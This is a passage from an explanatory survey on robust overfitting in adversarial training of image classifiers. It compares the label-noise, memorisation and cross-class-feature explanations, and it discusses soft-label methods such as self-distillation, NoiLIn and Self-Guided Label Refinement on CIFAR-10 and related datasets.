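K is the number of classes, and M is the number of balls of radius ρε needed to cover all N training images, with ρ at least 1. L_θ limits how fast the network's predictions can change as its input changes. The constant κ, also at least 1, determines how many of the images the bound applies to. Intuitively, a network whose predictions can't change quickly must give similar predictions throughout a ball, so fitting the labels in the ball makes it predict their average, which is close to the true distribution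 if the ball contains enough images.

If every image needs its own ball, M equals N. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the first term is then at least 4.3, which makes the bound useless because a total variation distance can never exceed 1. For the first term to be below 1 for at least half of the images, the balls must contain about 37 images on average. At a radius of 8/255, two photographs in the same ball differ by at most 16 brightness steps in any pixel value, so they are near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 can hardly have 37 near-duplicates for the typical image. Larger balls contain more images but increase the second term. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the bound is trivial for balls with one image, and they list as a limitation that the approximation may be poor for a network without careful regularisation.

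The theory makes label noise plausible but does not establish how much there is at 8/255. The direct evidence for the amount still comes from people labelling perturbed images.

### Robust overfitting

Practitioners usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images generally keeps improving or at least holds steady. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on perturbed test images rises while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting.

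They trained on CIFAR-10 for the usual 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy rose briefly after the first cut and then declined until the end of training. The table gives accuracy under PGD for several datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The final values are averages over the last five epochs.

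| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust accuracy fell less with the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, from 71.6% to 68.9% at a radius of about 0.5. Robust overfitting also occurs on ImageNet, so it is not limited to small images, although almost all the experiments on its causes use them. TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues reran it, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods over plain PGD training came from comparing their best epoch with PGD training's last epoch.

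Rice and colleagues tried the standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters and training on images with random patches masked out. None of them alone did better than early stopping, which selects the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Early stopping combined with half a million extra training images, labelled by another classifier, did better than early stopping alone. Cutting the learning rate more gradually only made the decline in robust accuracy more gradual.

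### Tests of the label-noise explanation

Label noise is a known cause of overfitting. A network tends to learn general patterns first and later memorise the labels that don't fit them, which makes its predictions on new images depend more on chance details of the training set. If copied labels have the same effect, a network should also overfit when it trains on images that were adversarially perturbed beforehand, even with no attack during training.

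Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They perturbed each image once, using a ten-step PGD attack on a separate robust network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs with standard training. With a perturbation radius of 16/255, the test error fell, rose clearly, and later fell again. The network did not overfit when trained on the unperturbed images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at a noise radius of 80/255, which they chose to bring the test error to a comparable level.

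So overfitting doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network, and harder images alone don't produce it. Attributing it to label noise requires assuming that the adversarial perturbations changed the true label distribution and the Gaussian noise did not. Dong and colleagues did not check this with human viewers. Gaussian noise as strong as 80/255 probably makes many 32-by-32 photographs harder to recognise, which would also spread the true distribution. Adversarial perturbations also contain patterns that networks associate with other classes, even where people see no difference. Teaching a network to call these patterns "dog" could harm it although the dog label is still correct. The perturbation radius was also twice the usual one.

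In two more experiments, Dong and colleagues varied the factors in Theorem 4.3. Robust overfitting weakened as they reduced the perturbation radius and disappeared at a radius of zero. To vary data quality, they scored each clean image by the average confidence of ten adversarially trained networks in its assigned label, then trained only on the highest-scoring images. At a radius of 8/255, networks trained on these subsets overfitted less. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same pattern, with almost no robust overfitting when training on the better half of the data. Removing images at random did not have this effect, so the smaller number of images doesn't explain it.

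Both results are in the direction the theorem predicts. But networks are also confident about images that are typical of their class, and they are unlikely to be confident about a clean image that an annotator mislabelled. Selecting by confidence therefore removes ambiguous images, unusual images and source label errors together, and the improvement could come from removing any of them.

### The second descent

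The test error in the fixed-set experiment fell a second time, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent and robust overfitting were separate phenomena. They found double descent as they increased the width of the network, with wider networks eventually doing better, but every network still lost robustness with longer training.

Dong and colleagues trained for much longer, at a constant learning rate. In a fairly large network (about nine million parameters), robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose for the rest of the run, and in a small one it only fell. They therefore describe robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent that usual training runs are too short to show. The second descent also appeared with two gradual learning-rate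 schedules and with other network designs. It was not apparent within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate was cut abruptly, as in the work of Rice and colleagues, possibly because the rate was by then too small for the network to change much further.

The connection with label noise comes from ordinary training. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained networks of different widths with up to 10% random labels. Without added noise, test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5% noise, a small bump appeared that was hard to tell from random variation. At 10%, the wider networks showed strong double descent, while the narrow ones showed almost none at any noise level. Network size has a similar effect in adversarial training.

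A second descent is still weak evidence for noisy labels. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) found a clear peak in test error on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, but also a fainter one without any. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes double descent to parts of the error that each fall and then rise, but reach their minimum at different times, so their sum can fall, rise and fall again. Noise can make such a curve easier to see, but the explanation would also apply to any other feature of adversarial training that makes the network learn some patterns much later than others.

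### Hard images and easy images

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes robust overfitting to one-hot labels. (The lead author, Yinpeng Dong, is not the Dong of the label-noise paper.) Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a network should not be fully confident about their worst perturbed versions, but one-hot labels train it to be. In this account, robust accuracy falls once the network starts to memorise these labels.

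Networks can fit completely random labels under adversarial training. With such labels on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on perturbed training images, while plain PGD training failed to converge. With true labels, two networks trained from different random starting points gave similar rankings of the training images by loss under attack. The Kendall coefficient was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same images were therefore hard for both networks, as expected if the difficulty is in the data. Penalising the network for moving away from a running average of its own earlier predictions reduced the drop from best to final robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.90 to 0.97 points.

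The memorisation account is more a version of the label-noise account than a rival to it. Both attribute robust overfitting to targets that are too confident for the perturbed images, and Yinpeng Dong and colleagues state that they don't mean errors in the original dataset. The accounts differ in which images cause the overfitting. Example 4.1 spreads the noise over the whole training set, whereas the memorisation account concentrates it in a group of hard images, so removing those images should help.

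Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, ran that test and found the opposite. They trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and left out images according to their current loss under attack. The network overfitted as usual when they removed high-loss images from epoch 100 onwards, just before overfitting normally starts, but robust overfitting disappeared when they removed low-loss images from the beginning of training. They conclude that the damage comes from images on which the attack has become too weak for the current network.

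However, an image's loss may be low because the network found the image easy all along or because it has just memorised the label. Yu and colleagues divided low-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell and those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting, and memorised images would be in that group. Removing these images as soon as their loss drops stops the network from fitting them further, which would also prevent it from memorising noisy labels.

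The other half of the experiment is harder to reconcile with memorisation, since removing the hardest images at epoch 100 should have helped. It also seems to contradict the finding that training on high-quality images almost eliminates robust overfitting, but the two studies selected images differently. Dong and colleagues scored clean images with ten networks before training began, while Yu and colleagues used one network's loss on a single perturbed version of each image at one point in training. An ambiguous photograph need not have an extreme loss at epoch 100. Scoring the images in advance and then tracking the loss of the low-quality ones through training would show whether they overlap with the hardest images.

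### The learning rate and the attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, object that memorised labels and double descent don't explain why adversarial training overfits when ordinary training hardly does. They look for the cause in the competition between the attack and the parameter updates, which ordinary training lacks. In their account, the two stay balanced at a high learning rate, and robust accuracy holds steady. Cutting the learning rate lets the network fit finer details around each training image, and the attack becomes too weak to counter this.

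They explain the damage by distinguishing robust features, which still predict the class under attack, from non-robust features, which predict it only on clean images. Suppose an attack adds non-robust cat features to a photograph of a dog. Before the learning-rate cut, the network classifies the result as a cat. Afterwards it memorises the correct answer, "dog", and so learns to associate those cat features with dogs. A test photograph of a real cat already contains such features, so an attacker only has to strengthen them to make the network answer "dog".

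Several experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Robust overfitting began whenever Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate, early or late, and larger cuts made it worse. They also collected perturbed images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The later network classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, and fewer than 25% if it had not. The account's most specific prediction is that if the network misclassified many training images of dogs as cats before the cut, it should misclassify more test images of cats as dogs after it. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and was almost absent without one.

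The label-noise account predicts the same relation between pairs of classes. If an attack makes a dog look like a cat to people as well, and the network learns to call the image "dog", the network will also make more mistakes on cats. The two accounts differ on what people see in the training image. In Wang and colleagues' account, the image can still be an obvious dog with a correct label, and the harm comes from patterns that people ignore.

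The objection about ordinary training is weaker against Dong and colleagues than against a general theory of memorised labels. Their label noise comes from perturbing the images, so ordinary training on unperturbed images doesn't have it. When they used perturbed images in ordinary training, the network overfitted. That experiment had no adversary during training, so an imbalance between attack and training can't be necessary for overfitting. It leaves open whether the network had memorised non-robust features.

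Robust overfitting also doesn't seem to require a cut in the learning rate. Dong and colleagues observed it at a constant rate of 0.1, whereas Wang and colleagues saw none until the end of their run. The difference may be due to training length or to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that Dong and colleagues left out of their long runs. Cutting the learning rate would then speed up overfitting that can also happen without the cut.

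Large radii are a better test because the accounts predict different things there. Label noise should keep growing with the radius, and on the simplest reading so should overfitting. Wang and colleagues varied the attack from none to 25 steps at a radius of 20/255. Overfitting became worse up to about 10/255 and then less severe. They argue that a network can't memorise the perturbed images when the attack is very strong. This explanation also fits the label-noise account, since noisy labels do harm only when the network manages to fit them. But overfitting then depends on the network's capacity to fit those labels as well, so the amount of noise alone no longer predicts it.

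### Features shared between classes

In a more recent explanation, one-hot labels cause robust overfitting even if the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are common to the CIFAR-10 classes "automobile" and "truck". They help the network rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the logit for "truck" on a photograph of a car. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on something only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. An attack can then succeed by disturbing fewer features.

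To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, where each logit is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. For each class, they averaged these products over perturbed test images, then computed how similar the classes' lists of products were. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, similarity increased until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped considerably by the end. This drop was much smaller with soft labels from a previously trained network, which also reduced robust overfitting.

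The measurements show that networks lose shared features as they overfit, but not that this loss causes the overfitting. A network that memorises individual images for some other reason might also drop shared features. Wei and colleagues add a mathematical model in which shared features help robust classification but are the first features that the training loss degrades. However, the model is simplified and uses synthetic data.

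Soft labels would help under either account. Dong and colleagues argue that they are closer to the true label distribution of the perturbed image, while Wei and colleagues argue that they stop penalising features shared between classes. A clear photograph of a car, perturbed so slightly that everyone still sees a car, could distinguish the two accounts. Its true label distribution is practically one-hot, so if Dong and colleagues are right, a label with 10% "truck" adds label noise and should not help. If Wei and colleagues are right, the same label could improve robustness, and should work better than one with 10% "frog".

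### Cures as evidence

Many methods reduce robust overfitting, and their inventors often present this as evidence for a particular cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. In its alternative, the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, instead of the training loss. The thesis reports that this eliminates robust overfitting, although elsewhere it says only "mitigates". Wang and colleagues prevent most robust overfitting by restraining the network or strengthening the attack after the learning rate falls, even when training lasts 500 epochs.

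Neither method requires finding out what the perturbed images show. Their success against robust overfitting still doesn't rule out inherited labels as a sufficient cause, because a method can keep a network from fitting noisy labels without correcting them, as early stopping does. The soft labels that Dong and colleagues propose are also inconclusive, since they would limit memorisation even if every inherited label were right. A remedy is therefore evidence for one cause only if it should fail under the other explanations.

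Researchers haven't settled on one explanation for robust overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that different kinds of overfitting have been studied in isolation, and proposes a common framework for them. One kind is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further approaches to robust generalisation, some based on the stability of training and others on the complexity of the representation the network needs.

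Researchers could test the label-noise account directly by asking people to label a large sample of perturbed training images from the epochs just before robust overfitting begins. They could then repeat the rest of the training twice, once without the images whose label distribution had clearly shifted and once without an equal number of unshifted images with the same loss. If copied labels are the main cause, only removing the shifted images should substantially reduce robust overfitting. If the network is instead memorising patterns that people can't see, or discarding features that classes share, the two runs should overfit about equally.

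## Giving adversarial examples better labels

People can label a sample of the perturbed images from a training run, but not all of them, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs produces ten million. Better labels therefore have to come from a fixed rule or another network. Most methods soften the label, but some change the attack so that the original label is still correct, and one corrects the network's output instead.

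### Uniform smoothing and self-distillation

The simplest soft label comes from label smoothing, which spreads a share r of the probability evenly over all K classes:

soft label = (1 − r) · one-hot label + r/K

With ten classes and r = 0.2, a picture labelled "dog" gets 0.82 for "dog" and 0.02 for each other class. Every picture labelled "dog" gets these same values, however ambiguous the picture is, and "frog" gets as much probability as "cat".

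Label smoothing does little against robust overfitting. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255. Moving 10% of the probability to the other classes raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.09% to 48.60%, and the final accuracy from 43.30% to 43.44%. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) used r = 0.2 and raised the final accuracy more, from 40.2% to 44.6%, but this was still almost four points below the accuracy at the best epoch.

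In knowledge distillation, a student network trains on a teacher network's predictions, which give each image its own soft label. In self-distillation, both networks have the same design. Chen and colleagues introduced self-distillation into adversarial training in 2021, using an adversarially trained teacher. They also used a second teacher trained on clean images and averaged the student's parameters over the course of training. Dong and colleagues argue that the adversarially trained teacher alone can prevent most robust overfitting if its predictions are adjusted well.

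### The rectified model probability

Their method first trains a teacher with ordinary adversarial training. It then trains a new network and labels each perturbed image x′ with what they call the rectified model probability:

label(x′) = λ · softmax(z(x′)/T) + (1 − λ) · one-hot label

Here z(x′) stands for the teacher's logits on the perturbed image, so the label can change when the perturbation changes what the image shows. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax. A value above 1 makes the prediction less confident and a value below 1 makes it more confident, but the order of the classes stays the same. The mixing weight λ determines how much of the label comes from the teacher rather than the inherited label.

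Suppose the teacher's logits for a perturbed image of a dog are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "horse". The plain softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With a temperature of T = 1.47, the value Dong and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, the probabilities are 0.567, 0.287 and 0.146. Mixing these probabilities with the one-hot label "dog", using weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.654, 0.230 and 0.116.

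In this case the two adjustments almost cancel out, because the teacher's top class is the inherited label. If the inherited label is "cat" instead, the same logits give 0.454 for "dog", 0.430 for "cat" and 0.116 for "horse", so "dog" ends up slightly more probable than the inherited label. At λ = 0.8, this happens whenever the teacher gives another class a probability more than 0.25 above that of the inherited class. With Chen and colleagues' fixed settings, T = 2 and λ = 0.5, it can never happen.

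Dong and colleagues offer two theorems in support. The first states that for a correctly classified image, some temperature brings the prediction at least as close to the true label distribution as before. This is trivially true, because T = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. The second makes a similar claim about λ for misclassified images, which λ = 1 trivially satisfies. The proof of the first theorem contains a more useful result. If the teacher ranks the truly most likely class first, some temperature brings its prediction at least as close to the true label distribution as the one-hot label is, in total variation distance.

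Finding that temperature for a single image would require knowing that image's true distribution, so Dong and colleagues choose one T and one λ for the whole dataset. They perturb held-out validation images and pick the values that minimise the average negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability that the soft label gives to the validation label. If the validation labels follow the true distribution of the perturbed images, this loss is smallest when the soft labels match that distribution.

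During this search, Dong and colleagues replace the one-hot label in the formula with the predictions of a network that has overfitted to the training labels, usually the last checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. Otherwise the search would always return λ = 0, because the one-hot label would be compared with itself.

A more serious problem is that the validation images keep their original labels after the attack. If the attack turns a horse into something people would call a dog, the search still rewards a high probability for "horse". Dong and colleagues argue that such inherited labels are noisy, so the search fits T and λ to the label distribution that the method is meant to correct. The search can still estimate how much weight to give the teacher's predictions on average, which may be enough to reduce overfitting.

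To check whether one setting can suit all images, they blended each CIFAR-10 training image with an image of another class and treated the proportions of the blend as its true label distribution. The best temperature for most correctly classified images was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best λ for most misclassified images was between 0.5 and 0.7. They consider these ranges narrow enough for a single setting. But for the logits 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.87 to 0.56. Blended images are also only a rough approximation of adversarial examples.

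### Less decay and a higher peak

Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, first at the best checkpoint and then at the last.

| Dataset | One-hot labels | Self-distillation, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | Self-distillation, fitted T and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% / 41.42% | 48.76% / 46.33% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
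| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% / 19.75% | 25.77% / 23.58% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% / 15.40% | 17.86% / 17.18% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the fitted labels reduce the accuracy gap between the best and last checkpoints from 5.93 to 0.25 points. They raise the last checkpoint's accuracy by 7.38 points, but early stopping alone would provide most of that gain. With early stopping already in use, the labels add 1.70 points at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, 1.57 on CIFAR-100 and 1.09 on Tiny-ImageNet.

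Preventing the decay in robust accuracy also reduces the need for early stopping, which lowers clean accuracy. With one-hot labels on CIFAR-10, stopping at the most robust checkpoint gives a clean accuracy of 82.67%, compared with 84.91% at the end of training. With the fitted labels, the final network has a clean accuracy of 84.47% and almost its best robust accuracy.

Fitting T and λ mainly affects the decay. Compared with the fixed settings, it raises the best robust accuracy by only 0.29 to 0.59 points. In similar experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation between repeated runs reached half a point, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

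The gain also depends on the training method. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.29% to 54.17% for a much wider network, but only from 48.50% to 48.75% for the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. TRADES already uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as a soft target for the perturbed one, so a teacher probably adds less.

### Labels from the network's own history

A separate teacher requires a second round of adversarial training. Yu, Li and colleagues avoid this with Self-Guided Label Refinement, in which the network helps to label its own training images. It makes a prediction for the clean image and one for the perturbed image, combines them into a weighted average q, and adds the result to a running average p:

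p_new = α · p_old + (1 − α) · q

label = r · p + (1 − r) · one-hot label

The running average makes the label depend on many earlier versions of the network. This matters because the network becomes overconfident late in training, including about its mistakes, while earlier versions are better calibrated (their confidence is closer to their accuracy).

Yu, Li and colleagues compared their method with several others on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255. Temporal ensembling is the running-average penalty from the memorisation study by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues. Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, but leaves the labels unchanged.

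| Method | PGD, 20 steps, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 50.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Self-distillation (Dong and colleagues) | 54.6% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 55.4% | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| Self-Guided Label Refinement | 56.4% | 51.2% | 50.2% |

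Self-Guided Label Refinement has the highest robust accuracy, but it leads temporal ensembling by only 0.6 points. Adversarial weight perturbation does as well as temporal ensembling, so a method can achieve most of this improvement without changing the one-hot labels. On CIFAR-100, refinement raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 22.7% to 27.5%, a much larger gain than Dong and colleagues reported on that dataset.

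Relying too much on the network's own predictions lowers accuracy. When Yu, Li and colleagues raised r from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the temperature, robust accuracy fell from 54.9% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%. Yet Dong and colleagues' search gave their teacher a weight of almost exactly 0.8. A weight that high may suit their teacher because it has finished training, whereas the early predictions in Yu, Li and colleagues' method come from a network that has learned very little.

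*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) deals with unreliable predictions by adjusting the mixing weight for each image. Its teacher is a running average of the student's parameters, and both the temperature and the basic weight λ follow a schedule during training. To get each image's weight, the algorithm starts with λ, subtracts the difference between the teacher's highest probability and its probability for the assigned class, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

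For the earlier example with the label "cat", the teacher gives "dog" 0.567 and "cat" 0.287, a difference of 0.28. A basic weight of 0.8 becomes 0.52, and the label is 0.295 for "dog", 0.629 for "cat" and 0.076 for "horse". Under this rule, no other class can get a higher probability than the assigned one. This protects the student from the teacher's mistakes, but it also prevents the method from correcting an error in the source label.

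The teacher in this algorithm predicts on the clean image, so the soft label can reflect ambiguity in the original photograph but not ambiguity that the perturbation introduces. If this method reduces robust overfitting, the improvement can't come from tracking semantic shifts.

### Why random noise can help

NoiLIn instead makes the labels worse on purpose. At the start of each epoch, it gives wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images, then runs adversarial training as usual. The share starts at 5%. Whenever robust accuracy on validation images declines over a window of ten epochs, the algorithm increases the share by a tenth, up to a maximum of 60%. For TRADES, the increase is a twentieth and the maximum is 40%. Starting with a lot of noise can make training fail.

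On the ResNet-18, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.09% to 48.74%, and the final accuracy rose from 43.30% to 47.93%. On a wider network, the best accuracy rose from 51.06% to 52.50% and the final accuracy from 45.29% to 50.62%. As with the soft labels, most of the benefit comes from robust accuracy falling less after its peak.

This need not contradict the idea that label noise causes robust overfitting, because the two kinds of noise behave differently. Suppose an attack makes a horse look like a dog. The inherited label is "horse" in every epoch, so the network can eventually memorise it. NoiLIn might label the same horse "frog" in one epoch and "ship" in another, and the network can't memorise a label that keeps changing. The changing labels also penalise excessive confidence. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.0001, its loss on that example is 9.2 in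 an epoch when the label is "frog".

Averaged over many epochs, random flipping resembles label smoothing. If 40% of the labels change to one of nine other classes at random, the expected loss on a given perturbed image is

0.6 · (−log p_y) + (0.4/9) · Σ (−log p_k), summed over the other nine classes

This is exactly the cross-entropy for a soft label with 0.6 on the original class and 0.044 on each of the others. But smoothing did not work as well in practice. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues increased smoothing on the same schedule as the noise, final robust accuracy reached only 45.23%. They suggest that labels that change give the network more varied training data, but acknowledge that this explanation is only intuitive.

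They also tested wrong labels separately in the attack and in the training step. Using wrong labels only in the attack raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. When a picture of a dog is labelled "frog", the attack alters the image to look less like a frog, so it stays easy to recognize as a dog. Using wrong labels in the training step reduced overfitting, whether or not the attack also used them.

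NoiLIn weakens the argument that soft labels work because they are closer to the true label distribution. Its labels are further from that distribution in every epoch, yet they prevent most of the decay. Anything that keeps the network from predicting its training labels with high confidence may have this effect. The shared-features explanation by Wei and colleagues doesn't obviously extend to NoiLIn, because its random labels carry no information about which classes are similar.

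### Attacks that preserve the meaning

If the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows, the inherited label needs no correction. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) looked at a few CIFAR-10 images after attacks on an adversarially trained network. With perturbations of 32/255, the class had changed completely, for example from a ship to an aeroplane. At 16/255, many images were ambiguous. At 8/255, the original class was still recognisable, but some images also had features of another class. They did not check these judgements with other viewers, and they acknowledge that they could not inspect every image.

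Their method trains on the one-hot label but uses a smoothed label for the attack, with 1 − α on the original class and the rest spread over the others. They argue that an ordinary attack erases features of the original class and adds features of another, while the smoothed label directs the attack towards pixels that all the classes share.

The gradient suggests a simpler explanation. The attack pushes a class's logit up when its slope is positive, which happens when the predicted probability for that class exceeds the label's. With a one-hot label "dog", the slope for "dog" is always negative, so the attack pushes that logit down. With α = 0.2, the label gives "dog" 0.8. If the network predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.9, the slope is +0.1, so the attack pushes the logit up and helps the network recognise the dog.

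Lee and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Networks with ordinary training are very confident, and even a tiny α greatly weakened the attack on one of them. That network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.3% at α = 0.00001 and 80.04% at α = 0.01. An adversarially trained network is less confident, and its accuracy rose more gradually, from 57.7% at α = 0.1 to 75.57% at α = 0.5. A weaker attack changes the image less, so the method may amount to training with a smaller perturbation.

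The effect on robustness was small and mixed. Added to TRADES on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.32% to 58.22%, and under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits instead of probabilities, from 54.38% to 54.97%. Added to MART, a variant that concentrates on images the network classifies with low confidence, it raised accuracy under PGD from 58.46% to 59.59% but lowered it under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 53.28% to 51.57%. Clean accuracy fell in both cases. Lee and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and since MART's accuracy rose under one attack and fell under the other, it isn't clear that the method makes that network more robust.

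They also trained at different radii and tested at 8/255. The best α was 0 for a training radius of 4/255, 0.2 for 8/255 and 0.4 for 16/255. This increase could mean that larger perturbations change the meaning more often, or that attacks at 16/255 are too strong for the network to learn from. To help distinguish these explanations, one could compare the smoothed attack with an ordinary one at a smaller radius, chosen so that both fool the network equally often.

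### Correcting the answer instead of the label

In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues keep the training label unchanged and try to undo the attack's effect on the prediction. They add a second network, the transition network, which takes the same image and outputs a table of probabilities. Each row corresponds to one class the classifier might predict for that image and gives the probability of each possible original class, given that prediction.

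Suppose the classifier assigns a perturbed image of a dog probabilities of 0.3 for "dog", 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse". For this image, the transition network estimates that the true label is "dog" with probability 0.9 if the classifier predicts "dog", 0.7 if it predicts "cat", and 0.2 if it predicts "horse". The corrected probability of "dog" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71, so the final answer is "dog".

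Both networks are trained together, using the clean image's label as the correct answer. The method therefore assumes that the inherited label is right and the classifier is wrong. If the perturbation has really turned the dog into a cat, the transition network learns to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

When the attacker targeted both networks together, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 39.01% to 39.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.27% to 12.45% on Tiny-ImageNet. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a transition network to a normally trained classifier and ran AutoAttack against the classifier alone. The combined system classified 79.90% of the images correctly. This result shows how well the transition network recognises attacks that weren't designed to fool it, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker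 who knows about the transition network.

### Copied mistakes and flattering attacks

When a teacher's prediction differs from the inherited label, it can mean that the perturbation changed what the image shows or that the teacher is wrong. The soft label doesn't distinguish between the two. In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, a majority of raters agreed with the network on only about one in nine of the perturbed images it misclassified. The proportion may differ for training images and weaker attacks, but it suggests that a student often learns its teacher's mistakes when the teacher's prediction differs from the label.

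Choosing a better temperature doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues note that their adjustment improves the labels over the whole training set but can't correct individual ones. Yu, Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own network's calibration. With their labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under PGD fell from 0.18 to 0.11 at the best checkpoint, but under Square Attack it rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

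Soft labels can also make a network look more robust than it is. A network can fit them partly by reacting less strongly to changes near the training images, without moving its decision boundaries further away. The gradients that an attack follows then become weak or misleading. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed such an effect when they flipped labels only between particular pairs of classes. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose considerably, which they attribute to obscured gradients.

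In the comparison by Yu, Li and colleagues, the measured gains depended heavily on the attack. Label smoothing gained 3.0 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack, while their own method gained 5.7 and 3.5 points. The gain from adversarial weight perturbation also fell, from 4.7 points to 2.9, so soft labels are not the only cause of such differences. Yu, Li and colleagues also attacked their network with images made to fool a different one. If the network's robustness came only from gradient masking, these images might fool it more often than a direct attack. They fooled it less often, which counts against severe masking, but accuracy on them was 64.0%, almost the same as the 63.9% of a network trained with one-hot labels.

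More recent results under AutoAttack still favour soft labels on average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares PGD training and TRADES with RSLAD and AdaAD, two methods that use a robust teacher's soft labels. Average robust accuracy was 51.25% for RSLAD and 50.91% for AdaAD, compared with 48.17% for TRADES and 46.44% for PGD training. On each network's worst class, RSLAD (25.5%) and AdaAD (24.7%) beat PGD training (16.8%) but not TRADES (25.9%).

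No single labelling method has clearly replaced the others. PGD training with one-hot labels and TRADES remain the usual baselines, and papers often add teachers' soft labels to them. Small differences between papers are hard to interpret because even their baseline results differ. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels, the best AutoAttack accuracy is 47.35%, 47.7% or 48.09% depending on the paper, and the final accuracy ranges from 40.2% to 43.30%.

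## How mislabelled training data makes a model vulnerable

Most of the methods for improving labels assume that the clean image's label is right. But suppose an annotator has labelled a photograph of a spaniel "cat". A large network that trains for long enough will usually learn to classify this photograph as a cat. This may barely reduce its accuracy on new images, because few of them are almost identical to this one. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well.

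The network classifies any image in some region around the mislabelled spaniel photograph as "cat". Photographs of other dogs lie outside that region, so the network classifies them correctly, but an attacker can alter the nearby ones so that they fall inside it.

### How many wrong labels it takes

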